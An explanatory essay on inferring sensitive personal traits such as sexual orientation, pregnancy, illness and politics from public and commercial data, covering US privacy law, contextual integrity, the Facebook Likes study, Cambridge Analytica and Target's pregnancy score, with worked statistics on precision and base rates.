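# Inferring sensitive personal attributes from public and commercial data, and the legal limits

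## Personal traces, inferences and what the law calls public

Attribute inference means deriving something a person has not disclosed, such as an illness, a religion or a plan to change jobs, from other data about that person. Shopkeepers and neighbours have always done this on a small scale. Companies and governments now do it with statistical models that learn from past cases which traces tend to go with which traits, then score people whose traits nobody has recorded. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) cites an overview of 327 inference studies in which researchers could infer attributes including politics, income, health, religion and sexual orientation. Several of these are sensitive attributes, traits that law or custom specially protects (European law calls data about them "special category data").

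Much of the data is lawful to view or buy, which makes the legal question harder than it would be for a stolen medical file. If anyone may read a post or order a copy of a property deed, it is not obvious what wrong a company commits by reading a million of them and drawing conclusions.

### Disclosed, observed and inferred data

Maria, an invented person, keeps a public social media account, browses the web at home and uses a loyalty card at her supermarket. When she posts that she has moved to Denver and taken up running, she discloses those facts herself. Websites and advertising companies log which pages she opens and how long she stays on them, and the supermarket stores a receipt each time she scans her card. Her browsing history and receipts are observed data, which are records of her behaviour that someone else made.

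Suppose Maria's receipts list sugar-free sweets and foot cream, she has read several pages about eye clinics, and she has posted about feeling tired after short runs. A model trained on other customers might give her a high probability of having diabetes. That estimate is inferred data, because Maria disclosed no illness and nobody observed one. It may be wrong, since she could be shopping for her father, but an insurer or advertiser who acts on it will still affect her.

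Some inferred labels describe categories that had no name before. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019) contrasts heart disease, which a doctor might discover by other means, with "rural everlasting". Data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal data, usually without dealing with the people concerned) invented that label for older, less educated people of low net worth in rural areas. Nissenbaum sees no clear privacy distinction between the two, because both sort people into classes for different treatment.

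Inference also differs from gathering facts that are already available. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes the two in its classification of privacy incidents involving large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It calls the gathering of facts attribute aggregation, and gives the example of an AI research tool that found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment on a web page. Few people would have come across the name, but the tool found it stated exactly and did not have to deduce it. For Maria, aggregation would mean putting her race results, her house deed and her old posts into one file.

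### Three things called "public"

People use "public" for at least three situations. Maria's posts are public because she showed them to everyone. The deed to her house is public because the state keeps it in a record open to inspection, with or without her consent. Her browsing history and receipts are public only in the loose sense that a stranger may be able to buy them. Posts and open records are publicly available information, which anyone may lawfully see, although the exact legal definitions vary. Data for sale is better described as commercially available information.

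Information can be legally private even when it is for sale, as a New Hampshire case shows. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an information broker, for two items sold on its website: $45 for Amy Boyer's social security number and $109 for her work address. He drove there and shot her dead. Her estate sued, and a federal court asked the state's Supreme Court which claims the law allowed. Justice Dalianis (2003), in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch*, treated the two items differently. A work address that members of the public can readily observe is not private, so buying or selling it is not an intrusion, even though Docusearch's subcontractor had lied to Boyer to get it. A social security number is disclosed to many institutions, but they are bound to keep it confidential, and a person may reasonably expect it to stay private.

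### Scoring a prediction

Claims about what a model can infer depend on how researchers measure success. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. An AUC of 0.85 means that the model ranks 85% of such pairs correctly, not that it classifies 85% of people correctly.

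The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait. Precision is the share of flagged people who have it, and recall is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags. If 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers have diabetes, a base rate of 2%, and a model flags 500 customers, 150 of them correctly, recall is 75%. Precision is only 30%, and 350 customers are wrongly labelled diabetic. If diabetes were ten times as common and the model's error rates among people with and without it stayed the same, precision would rise to about 84%. Rare traits are therefore hard to predict precisely. A model that called nobody diabetic would still be right about 98% of the customers in the original example.

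### The argument from public availability

A common defence of collecting and analysing such data rests on four premises:

1. The person gave the information up voluntarily.
2. Information that is already exposed carries no privacy interest.
3. An inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs.
4. Anyone who has lawfully obtained information is free to use and share it.

If all four hold, a company does not wrong Maria or anyone else at any stage when it lawfully obtains her posts, records and receipts, infers from them that she probably has diabetes, and sells that conclusion to an insurer.

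Nissenbaum calls much the same reasoning the "prevailing logic" of privacy regulation, though she opposes it. Service providers assert one version of premise 1 in their privacy policies when they say that customers have traded data for services. The third-party doctrine in constitutional law is similar. Under it, Americans generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Premise 1 fits a post better than a court record, because few people choose to be sued. Someone defending the argument would rely on premise 2 for court records instead.

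Premise 3 is intuitively appealing. A friend with medical training might read Maria's posts and guess that she has diabetes, and nobody would call that an intrusion. Nissenbaum reports that defenders of commercial inference invoke the right to think and reason, as well as the First Amendment's protection of speech. Solove attacks the link between premises 1 and 3, arguing that a shopper who agrees to let a store record her purchases of soap and lotion has not agreed to reveal her health. To support premise 4, defenders often treat data as property that its owner may use, sell or transfer in a corporate takeover.

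The premises support different steps, from acquiring the data to selling the result, so a critic can reject the conclusion by refuting any one of them. That would show that public availability alone does not excuse the practice, though the practice might still be lawful.

### The root in American privacy torts

Premise 2 and part of premise 4 have a long history in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue. Two privacy torts matter most here. One is intrusion upon seclusion, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), an influential summary of case law that many courts have adopted. Under this rule, a person is liable for intentionally intruding on someone's solitude or private concerns in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if the intruder publishes nothing. The *Restatement*'s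 examples include looking into upstairs windows with binoculars and opening private mail.

*Publicity Given to Private Life*, in the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), covers spreading a private matter rather than prying into it. Here too the publicity must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the matter must not be of legitimate public concern. The official comment excludes liability for further publicizing what is already public, such as a date of birth, a marriage or the pleadings in a lawsuit. It also excludes liability for publicizing what people leave open to view, so a man photographed walking down a street normally has no claim. An income tax return stays private because the public may not inspect it.

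Courts have reached the same result for intrusion. William Wolf, a Washington lawyer, asked the business magazine *Regardie's* to leave him out of an article on wealthy property developers. The magazine then listed him among the city's 100 richest people, with details of his buildings and bank shares. In *Wolf v. Regardie* (1989), Senior Judge Gallagher found it "hardly persuasive" that consulting public records about Wolf could intrude on his seclusion, and ruled that gathering information from third parties was not intrusion either. Wolf's publicity claim failed because the facts appeared in court files, tax ledgers and agency records. On that point Gallagher also relied on *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may not punish truthful publication of information in court records open to the public.

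Even trespass may not change the outcome. Chief Judge Murphy (2000), in *Irving M. Furman, et al. v. Hubert Austin Sheppard, et al*, considered an investigator who slipped through the electronic gate of a private Maryland yacht club and filmed a family on their yacht. The father was suing over a personal injury, which in the court's view lowered his expectation of privacy. The court found no intrusion, because people boating on the public waterway could have seen the same thing. The family also complained that viewers of the tape would infer that they were rich, and that someone might kidnap their daughter. The court upheld the dismissal of every claim without treating that inference separately from the footage.

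The rule applies to sensitive attributes too. After a man helped to foil an attempt on President Ford's life, two newspapers reported that he was gay, and he sued them. DMLP's *Publication of Private Facts*, an online legal guide, explains that he lost because hundreds of people in several cities already knew. The fact was not private, even though many more people learned it from the newspapers.

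These torts have other limits that affect the data trade. "Publicity" means communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is sure to become public knowledge. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a creditor who posts a customer's debt in his shop window is liable, while one who writes to the customer's employer is not. Selling Maria's diabetes score to a single insurer would probably not count as publicity either, although the drafters left room for courts to extend the tort. The separate tort of appropriating someone's name or likeness does not help much. In the Docusearch case, Dalianis rejected that claim because the broker's client was paying for the information and not for Boyer's reputation. The court did hold that brokers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people whose information they sell, but it based that duty on the foreseeable risk of stalking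 and identity theft.

### Practical obscurity and contextual integrity

One standard reply to the argument rests on practical obscurity, the protection that scattered information has because it is hard to find and combine. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) made the phrase prominent. A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal history summary, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. They relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and wanted only the entries that were already matters of public record. An appeals court had considered Medico's privacy interest in such entries minimal at best.

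The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, archives and police stations might turn up and a computerised summary in one place. He reasoned that if the contents had been freely available, the government would not have needed to spend money compiling them and the journalists would not have needed the Act to get them. State law supported this view, since 47 states substantially restricted access to criminal history summaries even though the individual events were on public record. The Court also cited an earlier case in which it had recognised a privacy interest in Air Force Academy disciplinary summaries, even though the Academy had posted them on 40 squadron bulletin boards. It had done so partly because former colleagues might have forgotten the incident or never known whom it concerned.

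Against the privacy interest, Stevens gave little weight to disclosure that would reveal nothing about how an agency did its job. The Court therefore held that the Act's privacy exemption covers rap sheets on private citizens as a category. This directly challenges premise 2, but the case was only about what the government must release. In a footnote citing *Cox Broadcasting*, Stevens distinguished privacy under the Act from privacy in tort or under the Constitution. The law could thus protect Medico's compiled record in the same year that Wolf lost his claim over facts from public files.

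The other standard reply, unlike practical obscurity, does not depend on how hard information is to find. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that privacy consists in information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from, and she developed the idea specifically to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. A full description of a flow has five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or sale. A change in any one of these may make an acceptable flow unacceptable. On this view, ten shoppers who glimpse Maria's trolley on ten different days are not equivalent to one company that records and keeps its contents every time.

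A breach of existing norms counts against a new practice but does not settle whether the practice is acceptable. In her later article, Nissenbaum says an evaluator should weigh the interests of those affected, then broader ethical and political values, and then the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, protects health as well as patients' feelings, because people who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, and may infect others. The same purpose can favour disclosure, as when doctors report a contagious disease to health officials.

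Contextual integrity also bears on premise 3. Nissenbaum denies that the loose norms governing weight or step counts automatically extend to a heart condition inferred from them. She suggests that the strict norms about pregnancy might even come to restrict the data about vitamins and toiletries used to infer it. She concedes a difficulty with the rawest data, however. Mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning until someone analyses them, so they escape the norms on which her theory relies.

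## Facebook Likes: predicting private traits from listed preferences

A Facebook Like is a click that links a user's name to a page, such as one for a band, a brand or a television show. In the early 2010s Likes were public by default, so a company that analysed them could say that users had published the information themselves. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how much they could learn about users from their Likes. Much of the later research on trait prediction built on their article.

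The researchers recruited 58,466 volunteers in the United States through myPersonality, a Facebook application that Stillwell owned. Volunteers shared their Likes and profiles, and some also took psychological tests or answered questions about their lives. The researchers checked their predictions of sexual orientation against the "Interested in" field of the profile, which led them to label 4.3% of the men as gay. For ethnicity, they looked at the profile pictures of 7,000 randomly chosen users. For drug use, they relied on a survey that only 856 people answered.

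### From a table of Likes to a probability

The method starts with a table that has one row for each user and one column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contains 1 if the user liked the page and 0 otherwise. Only about 10 million of the table's 3.3 billion cells contain a 1. Here is a toy version with five invented men and four pages, with two extra columns for the scores that the next step produces:

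| | Britney Spears | Desperate Housewives | Wu-Tang Clan | Shaq | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Carl | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The second step, singular value decomposition, compresses the table. It finds weighted combinations of Likes, called components, that reproduce as much of the table as possible with few numbers. In the toy table, component 1 gives Wu-Tang Clan and Shaq a weight of 0.71 each, and component 2 gives the same weight to Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. A man's score on a component is the sum of the weights of the pages he liked. Two scores replace each man's four entries, but they no longer distinguish Britney Spears fans from *Desperate Housewives* fans. Kosinski and colleagues kept 100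 components for most traits but only 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, because fewer users had supplied that information.

The third step is regression, which learns from people whose trait is known how much weight each component should carry. For a yes-or-no trait the researchers used logistic regression, which turns the scores C₁ and C₂ into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂))

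Suppose that Adam has said he is gay, Dev and Eli have said they are heterosexual, and Ben and Carl have said nothing. If the fitted regression has α = 0, β₁ = −2 and β₂ = 2, Dev's probability of being gay is about 6% and Carl's is about 80%. Carl gets the same probability as Adam although the two have no Like in common. The only link between them is Ben, who liked both pages, and the model can use that link without data on his orientation.

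For numerical traits such as age, the researchers used linear regression, which adds up the weighted scores without converting the total to a probability. They tested every model by tenfold cross-validation. They split the users into ten groups, trained the model on nine and predicted the traits of the tenth, then repeated this until every group had been tested.

### Results by trait

The article reports these AUCs for traits with two categories:

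| Distinction | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual men | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual women | 0.75 |
| Uses drugs or does not | 0.65 |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 |

Accuracy varied just as widely for numerical traits. The correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For openness to experience, a personality trait, it was 0.43, close to the 0.50 that the researchers give as the correlation between people's scores when they take the same questionnaire twice.

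The predictions depended little on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an openly gay page such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The model relied on popular pages that were each only weakly informative, including those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Some strong predictors had no visible connection with the trait they predicted. The best-known example is the page for curly fries, which predicted high intelligence. A user who wanted to hide his orientation could avoid openly gay pages, but he could hardly have guessed which other pages to avoid.

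### What an AUC of 0.88 means

The article's abstract states that the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". The figure is an AUC, though a reader could easily mistake it for accuracy. Each "case" is a pair of men, one gay and one heterosexual.

To classify one man at a time, someone has to choose a threshold score above which the model flags him. If the scores of gay and heterosexual men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a threshold that catches about 80% of gay men and wrongly flags about 20% of heterosexual men. Take 10,000 men, of whom 5%, or 500, are gay:

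- The model flags 400 of the 500 gay men and misses 100.
- It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 heterosexual men.
- Of the 2,300 flagged men, 400 are gay, so precision is about 17%.

A stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of heterosexual men would flag about 125 gay men and 95 heterosexual men. This would raise precision to about 57% but miss three-quarters of the gay men. For political affiliation, the AUC is slightly lower, at 0.85, but it allows a precision of about 77% in an electorate split evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

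Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) made the same calculation in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, which criticised studies that predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If 4% of people are gay and a classifier is right about 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, only 27% of those it flags as gay are gay. Even if it identified every gay person, it would have to be right about roughly 96% of straight people for most of its flags to be correct.

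They also objected that the face studies used people who had declared their orientation, in one case on a dating site, and who may have wanted others to see it. The Likes study has the same weakness, because its gay men were those who had filled in a profile field, and men who hide their orientation may choose their Likes differently. The model's accuracy for those men is unknown, although they have the most to lose from being identified.

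A precision of 17% may be good enough for an advertiser. A company selling holidays to gay men could show its advertisement to 2,300 men rather than 10,000 and still reach 400 of the 500 who are gay. Gay men are about three and a half times as common in the flagged group as in the full 10,000, and each wasted advertisement costs very little.

A persecutor might tolerate the errors too, because they harm other people. If a police force or a gang attacked everyone on the list, 1,900 of its 2,300 victims would be heterosexual. It could also use the list as a first filter and investigate each person by other means. Either way, low precision does not protect the people on the list. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's freedom or life.

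### Comparison with human judges

Much of the appeal of premise 3, that an inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs, comes from comparing the inference to a perceptive friend's. Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell tested that comparison in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), in which 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

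The comparison was somewhat uneven because the human judges filled in a questionnaire of only ten items. Accuracy was also measured against how people described themselves, which may differ from how they behave. Other results are weaker. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies and found that social media data predicted the five main personality traits with correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.43 for income predicted from Likes and status updates.

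These correlations are too low to describe an individual with confidence, though a friend's judgment is no better. But a friend forms an opinion of a few dozen people who have chosen to know him, while a company can score millions of strangers in the same way and keep the results.

### Predicting people from their friends

Friends' profiles can reveal a person's private traits even if that person likes nothing and leaves their own profile blank. In 2007 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began a class project called "Gaydar". ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009) says they studied the friend lists of 1,544 men who identified on Facebook as straight, 21 as bisexual and 33 as gay. Their program then scored 947 men who had stated no orientation. Marcus (2009), in *'Too much information'*, reports that the share of a man's friends who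 were gay men was 3 to 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men.

The students knew privately that ten of the undeclared men were gay, and the program identified all ten. This tested recall on a small sample but did not test precision, because the students could not check how many of the other men the program had mislabelled. The program did less well with women and with bisexual men. The data were not fully public. Jernigan and Mistree belonged to MIT's Facebook network, and Marcus notes that this gave them access to friend lists that members could hide from outsiders.

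*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) studied Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, on a much larger scale. The study took about a million users who had stated a romantic interest in men, women or both, hid the answers of a random share of them, and predicted the hidden answers from the users' social connections. It repeated the test with different shares of users disclosing. As more people disclosed, predictions improved for almost every group, but the improvement was about 12 times as steep for gay men as for heterosexual men. A gay man who doesn't disclose his orientation therefore loses privacy as other users disclose theirs. Gay women were much harder to identify, with precision reaching 60% but recall staying between 2% and 4%.

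The same researchers predicted the orientation of people without accounts. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could pick a date and treat everyone who joined later as an outsider. They used only the contact lists of existing members. For most groups, predictions about outsiders improved as the network grew. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, found that network size and members' willingness to share contact lists multiply each other's effect. Neither article shows that any company keeps "shadow profiles" of outsiders. In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia says only that platforms have the means to do so.

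In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell analysed about 31 million Twitter posts by 927 people and the 15 contacts each of them mentioned most. They used the statistics of the text to estimate predictability, the chance that an ideal algorithm would correctly guess a person's next word. Predictability was about 53% from a person's own earlier posts, and about the same from the posts of eight or nine contacts. With an unlimited number of contacts, the estimate levelled off at 61% without the person's own posts and 64% with them. Bagrow and colleagues concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after someone deleted their account.

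That 95% is a ceiling for guessing words, many of them common ones, and is weak evidence of how well an illness or a religion can be guessed. When the researchers replaced real contacts with randomly chosen users as a control, predictability still levelled off at about 51%, which is 80% of the maximum. Most of the 95% therefore reflects ordinary English and shared news, and real friends add about ten percentage points to predictability. Bagrow and colleagues identified contacts from each person's own posts, so for someone who never joined, a platform would need another source, such as the address books its members upload.

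Data about strangers can also help predict a person's movements. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews research in which friends' data generally predicted a person's movements better, but a large enough group of non-friends who visited the same places sometimes did better than a few friends, so choosing discreet friends would not prevent such predictions.

These results undermine premise 1, that the person gave the information up voluntarily. A model can label a man as gay from his friends' profiles when he has disclosed nothing himself, whereas a man who likes Britney Spears at least chose to click, even if he did not foresee what a model would infer from it. Sarigol and colleagues report that Facebook officials once defended collecting outsiders' contact details by arguing that members had submitted them voluntarily and that the details were therefore Facebook's property. Even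 if the members consented, that did not amount to consent from the outsiders.

Jason Kaufman, a Harvard researcher, told ABC News that the MIT project was nothing new, because people commonly judge others by their acquaintances. He is right that people do this, which supports premise 3 but doesn't fix the problem with premise 1. Someone defending the use of friends' data would do better to drop premise 1 and argue that the friends lawfully exposed their own profiles, though they could then no longer tell the man that he should have kept quiet.

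### Cambridge Analytica

The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica combined predictions from Likes with access to data about app users' friends. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described the scheme in its complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). In late 2013 or early 2014, the firm learned that researchers at the University of Cambridge could predict personality from Likes. It approached academics there and reached an agreement with Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer in psychology. Kogan was especially useful because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook was about to stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year.

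In the summer of 2014 the project paid people a few dollars each to answer a survey and let the app collect their Facebook data. Half at first refused to share the data. The project then assured people that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information", but the app still collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead to named profiles. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people took part. Kogan trained a model on their answers and Likes, then used it to score many of their 50 to 65 million friends, who had not taken the survey. He generally wanted at least ten Likes before trusting a score. The project also matched the profiles to US voter records so that campaigns could link personality scores to individual voters.

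LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports that the FTC's commissioners unanimously found in December 2019 that the firm had engaged in deceptive practices. The charge about the Facebook data was that the app had deceived survey-takers about collecting identifiable information. Their friends had a stronger complaint about consent, because nobody had asked for it, but the deception charge did not rest on their treatment, since they had received no false promise. The FTC also did not charge that predicting someone's personality was unlawful in itself.

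Whether the firm's profiling affected any election is disputed. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), reported the end of its investigation in a letter to Parliament. The letter, quoted in the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), described the firm's methods as mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". According to Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation*, the regulator found that the firm had bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly on US voters, to combine with Kogan's data. It also found some evidence that employees were worried about their leaders' statements. Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in EU referendum, finds ICO* adds that the regulator found no significant involvement by the firm in the 2016 Brexit vote.

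A former member of the parliamentary committee that had investigated the firm disagreed that this closed the matter. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), he argued that the letter answered a narrow set of questions. It left out, for example, a Channel 4 News report that Donald Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Evidence that a campaign targeted certain voters does not show that personality scores changed how anyone voted, and the modest correlations in the published research are a reason to doubt that the scores were very effective. The regulator's finding that the technology was ordinary is only partly reassuring, because if the firm had no secret method, other consultants with similar data could have built much the same thing.

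### Traits in Reddit comments

Simple models can also predict traits from text, which people leave on many more sites than Likes. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) analysed more than a million Reddit comments by users who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type on the site. An existing program turned each comment into a list of numbers, much as the components do for Likes. A logistic regression or a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, then predicted the trait. Both are far simpler than the language models that can now profile people from web pages.

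Agarwalla and Sayer measured success by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each group and averages the results. On average, their models scored 0.232 higher than always guessing the most common group. The gains were larger for gender, being from the United States and being under 25 (0.24 to 0.25) than for personality types (0.20 to 0.23).

Those gains are smaller than they look. When two groups are equal in size, always guessing the same one yields a macro-F1 of about 0.33, while guessing at random yields 0.50, so random guessing would count as a gain of about 0.17. The researchers had also searched for promising combinations of forum and trait before the final test, so their average does not represent Reddit as a whole.

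The most revealing forums were often unexpected. Feminist forums did not make gender especially easy to predict, and a forum about personality types was poor for predicting personality. Forums about money and basic income were more revealing, partly because users there discussed their own circumstances. Some users may have stated the answer outright, as in "I'm a single male", and a model that picks up such a phrase is detecting a disclosed fact rather than inferring a private one.

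## Target's pregnancy score: predicting future events from purchases and posts

Facebook Likes helped researchers predict traits that people already had, such as their politics or sexual orientation. Retailers also want to predict upcoming changes in a customer's life. In the 1980s, researchers found that shoppers buy things like soap and toothpaste out of habit, and that shopping habits are more likely to change when people marry, move house or divorce. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) described how the American retailer Target used this idea to find customers who were expecting a baby.

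In 2002 two colleagues from marketing asked Andrew Pole, a new statistician at Target, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant "even if she didn't want us to know". Births usually appear in public records, so new parents receive offers from many companies almost at once. Target wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester, before its competitors knew, so it tried to infer which customers were pregnant.

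### From a gift registry to a score

Target gave each shopper a Guest ID number wherever it could. It linked that number to the shopper's credit card and coupon purchases, survey answers, refunds and visits to its website. Duhigg adds that a retailer could also buy data on a shopper's job history, ethnicity or divorce, though Target would not tell him what it bought.

Pole used Target's baby-shower registry, where women had entered their due dates, to compare what pregnant customers bought at each stage of pregnancy. Women on the registry bought more calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks of pregnancy, and larger quantities of unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Purchases of scent-free soap, extra-big bags of cotton balls and washcloths suggested that the delivery date was close. Pole used about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate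 her due date.

Duhigg does not give the formula, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how weak clues can add up. Suppose that 2% of a store's regular female customers are pregnant, or odds of 1 to 49. If pregnant women are five times as likely as other women to buy a lot of unscented lotion, that purchase raises the odds to 5 to 49, or a probability of about 9%. A mineral supplement with the same ratio raises the probability to 34%, and a third product with a ratio of four raises it to 67%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the purchases are otherwise unrelated, but a woman with sensitive skin may buy unscented lotion and scent-free soap together without being pregnant. A regression can allow for such overlaps because it fits the weights of all the products at once.

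Pole then scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant. It is not known how many of them were. The article's one precise figure, an 87% chance of pregnancy, is for a customer whom a Target employee invented as an example. The women on the registry had announced their pregnancies, and women hiding a pregnancy may have shopped differently.

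Solove took his example of the shopper who buys soap and lotion from this case. The baby registry is another problem for premise 3, that an inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs. Target could interpret one woman's lotion purchases only because other women had given it their due dates in order to receive presents. As far as anyone has shown, Target held both sets of data lawfully, but it added other women's data, as well as reasoning, to the receipts of a woman who had told it nothing about a pregnancy.

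### The angry father

According to Duhigg, a man walked into a Target store outside Minneapolis about a year after Pole built the model. He was holding coupons for baby clothes and cribs that the company had sent to his daughter, who was still in high school, and asked whether Target was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, then called a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August.

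The story soon became better known than the programme. *Forbes* ran it under the headline "How Target Figured Out A Teen Girl Was Pregnant Before Her Father Did". Within two weeks of Duhigg's article, Verdict's legal commentary *Should Target Tell Your Loved Ones You Are Pregnant, Or Should You?* (2012) presented it as fact that a father had learned of a pregnancy from coupons.

The evidence for the programme is much stronger than the evidence for the story. Pole himself described the model to Duhigg until Target told him to stop, and he had already presented it at an industry conference in 2010. The story comes from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information but refused to say which ones.

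Even if the conversation took place, nobody has shown that the model led to the coupons. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) quotes a book in which Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to the conference, raises this objection. The daughter might have been put in the wrong marketing group by accident. Siegel also pointed out that Target disguised its baby advertisements. A Target executive had told Duhigg that some women reacted badly to undisguised ones in tests, so the company began placing nappies next to lawn mowers and baby clothes next to wineglasses. A mailing disguised in this way is unlikely to have alarmed the father.

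Siegel's second point depends on whether the disguise began before or after the man's visit, which Duhigg does not say. Siegel also had a professional interest in defending predictive analytics. But his first point stands, and in any case one correct guess would not show how many teenagers received the same coupons without being pregnant.

The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky also quotes, gave a different reason for the mixed coupons: Target knew that many of the women receiving them were not pregnant. This is plausible, because few shoppers are pregnant. Both reasons could be true. If the executive's account is right, however, the disguise weakens premise 1, since a company can't easily claim that customers accept a practice when it hides the practice because they objected.

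### Illness in posts and receipts

Target's score detected pregnancies that had already begun, and medical researchers have tried to detect illnesses that no doctor has yet recorded. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked patients at a large urban emergency department to share their Facebook posts and medical records. The analysis covered 683 patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. For each of these 114, the researchers chose about five patients without one, and they used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis.

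Their model counted how often each patient used certain words, two-word phrases and topics (groups of words that tend to occur together). It reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for demographic data alone. Patients who later received a diagnosis used "I", "me" and "my" more often and wrote more about tears, loneliness and hospitals.

The researchers then tested how early the signal appeared, using 307 patients who had written enough in each of seven six-month periods. The AUC was 0.72 for posts from the six months just before the diagnosis and 0.62 for posts written three to nine months before it. These results are modest. Under the same bell-curve assumption used for Likes, a model with an AUC of 0.69 that caught about 64% of the patients with depression would be wrong about roughly three-quarters of those it flagged.

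Eichstaedt and colleagues found the model about as accurate as standard screening questionnaires, but the questionnaire figures came from a separate study of elderly people. It is also doubtful how much of the result is prediction, because doctors often miss depression. Some patients were probably already ill when they wrote the posts, and the model detected the illness before a doctor recorded it. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* (2020) reports that Facebook activity could identify people with schizophrenia-type or mood disorders more than a year before their first psychiatric hospital stay. The same doubt applies there, because people are often ill for a long time before they enter hospital.

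Posts also carry information about physical illness. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019) examined about 20 million words written by 999 patients. Facebook language improved on predictions from demographic data for 18 of 21 disease categories. It was particularly effective at predicting diabetes, which the model in the first section inferred for Maria.

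Some researchers now assess depression by asking people directly. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) contrasts the analysis of Facebook posts with methods in which people describe their mood in their own words and a language model scores the answer. Unlike people posting on Facebook, those who answer such questions know that someone is assessing their mental health.

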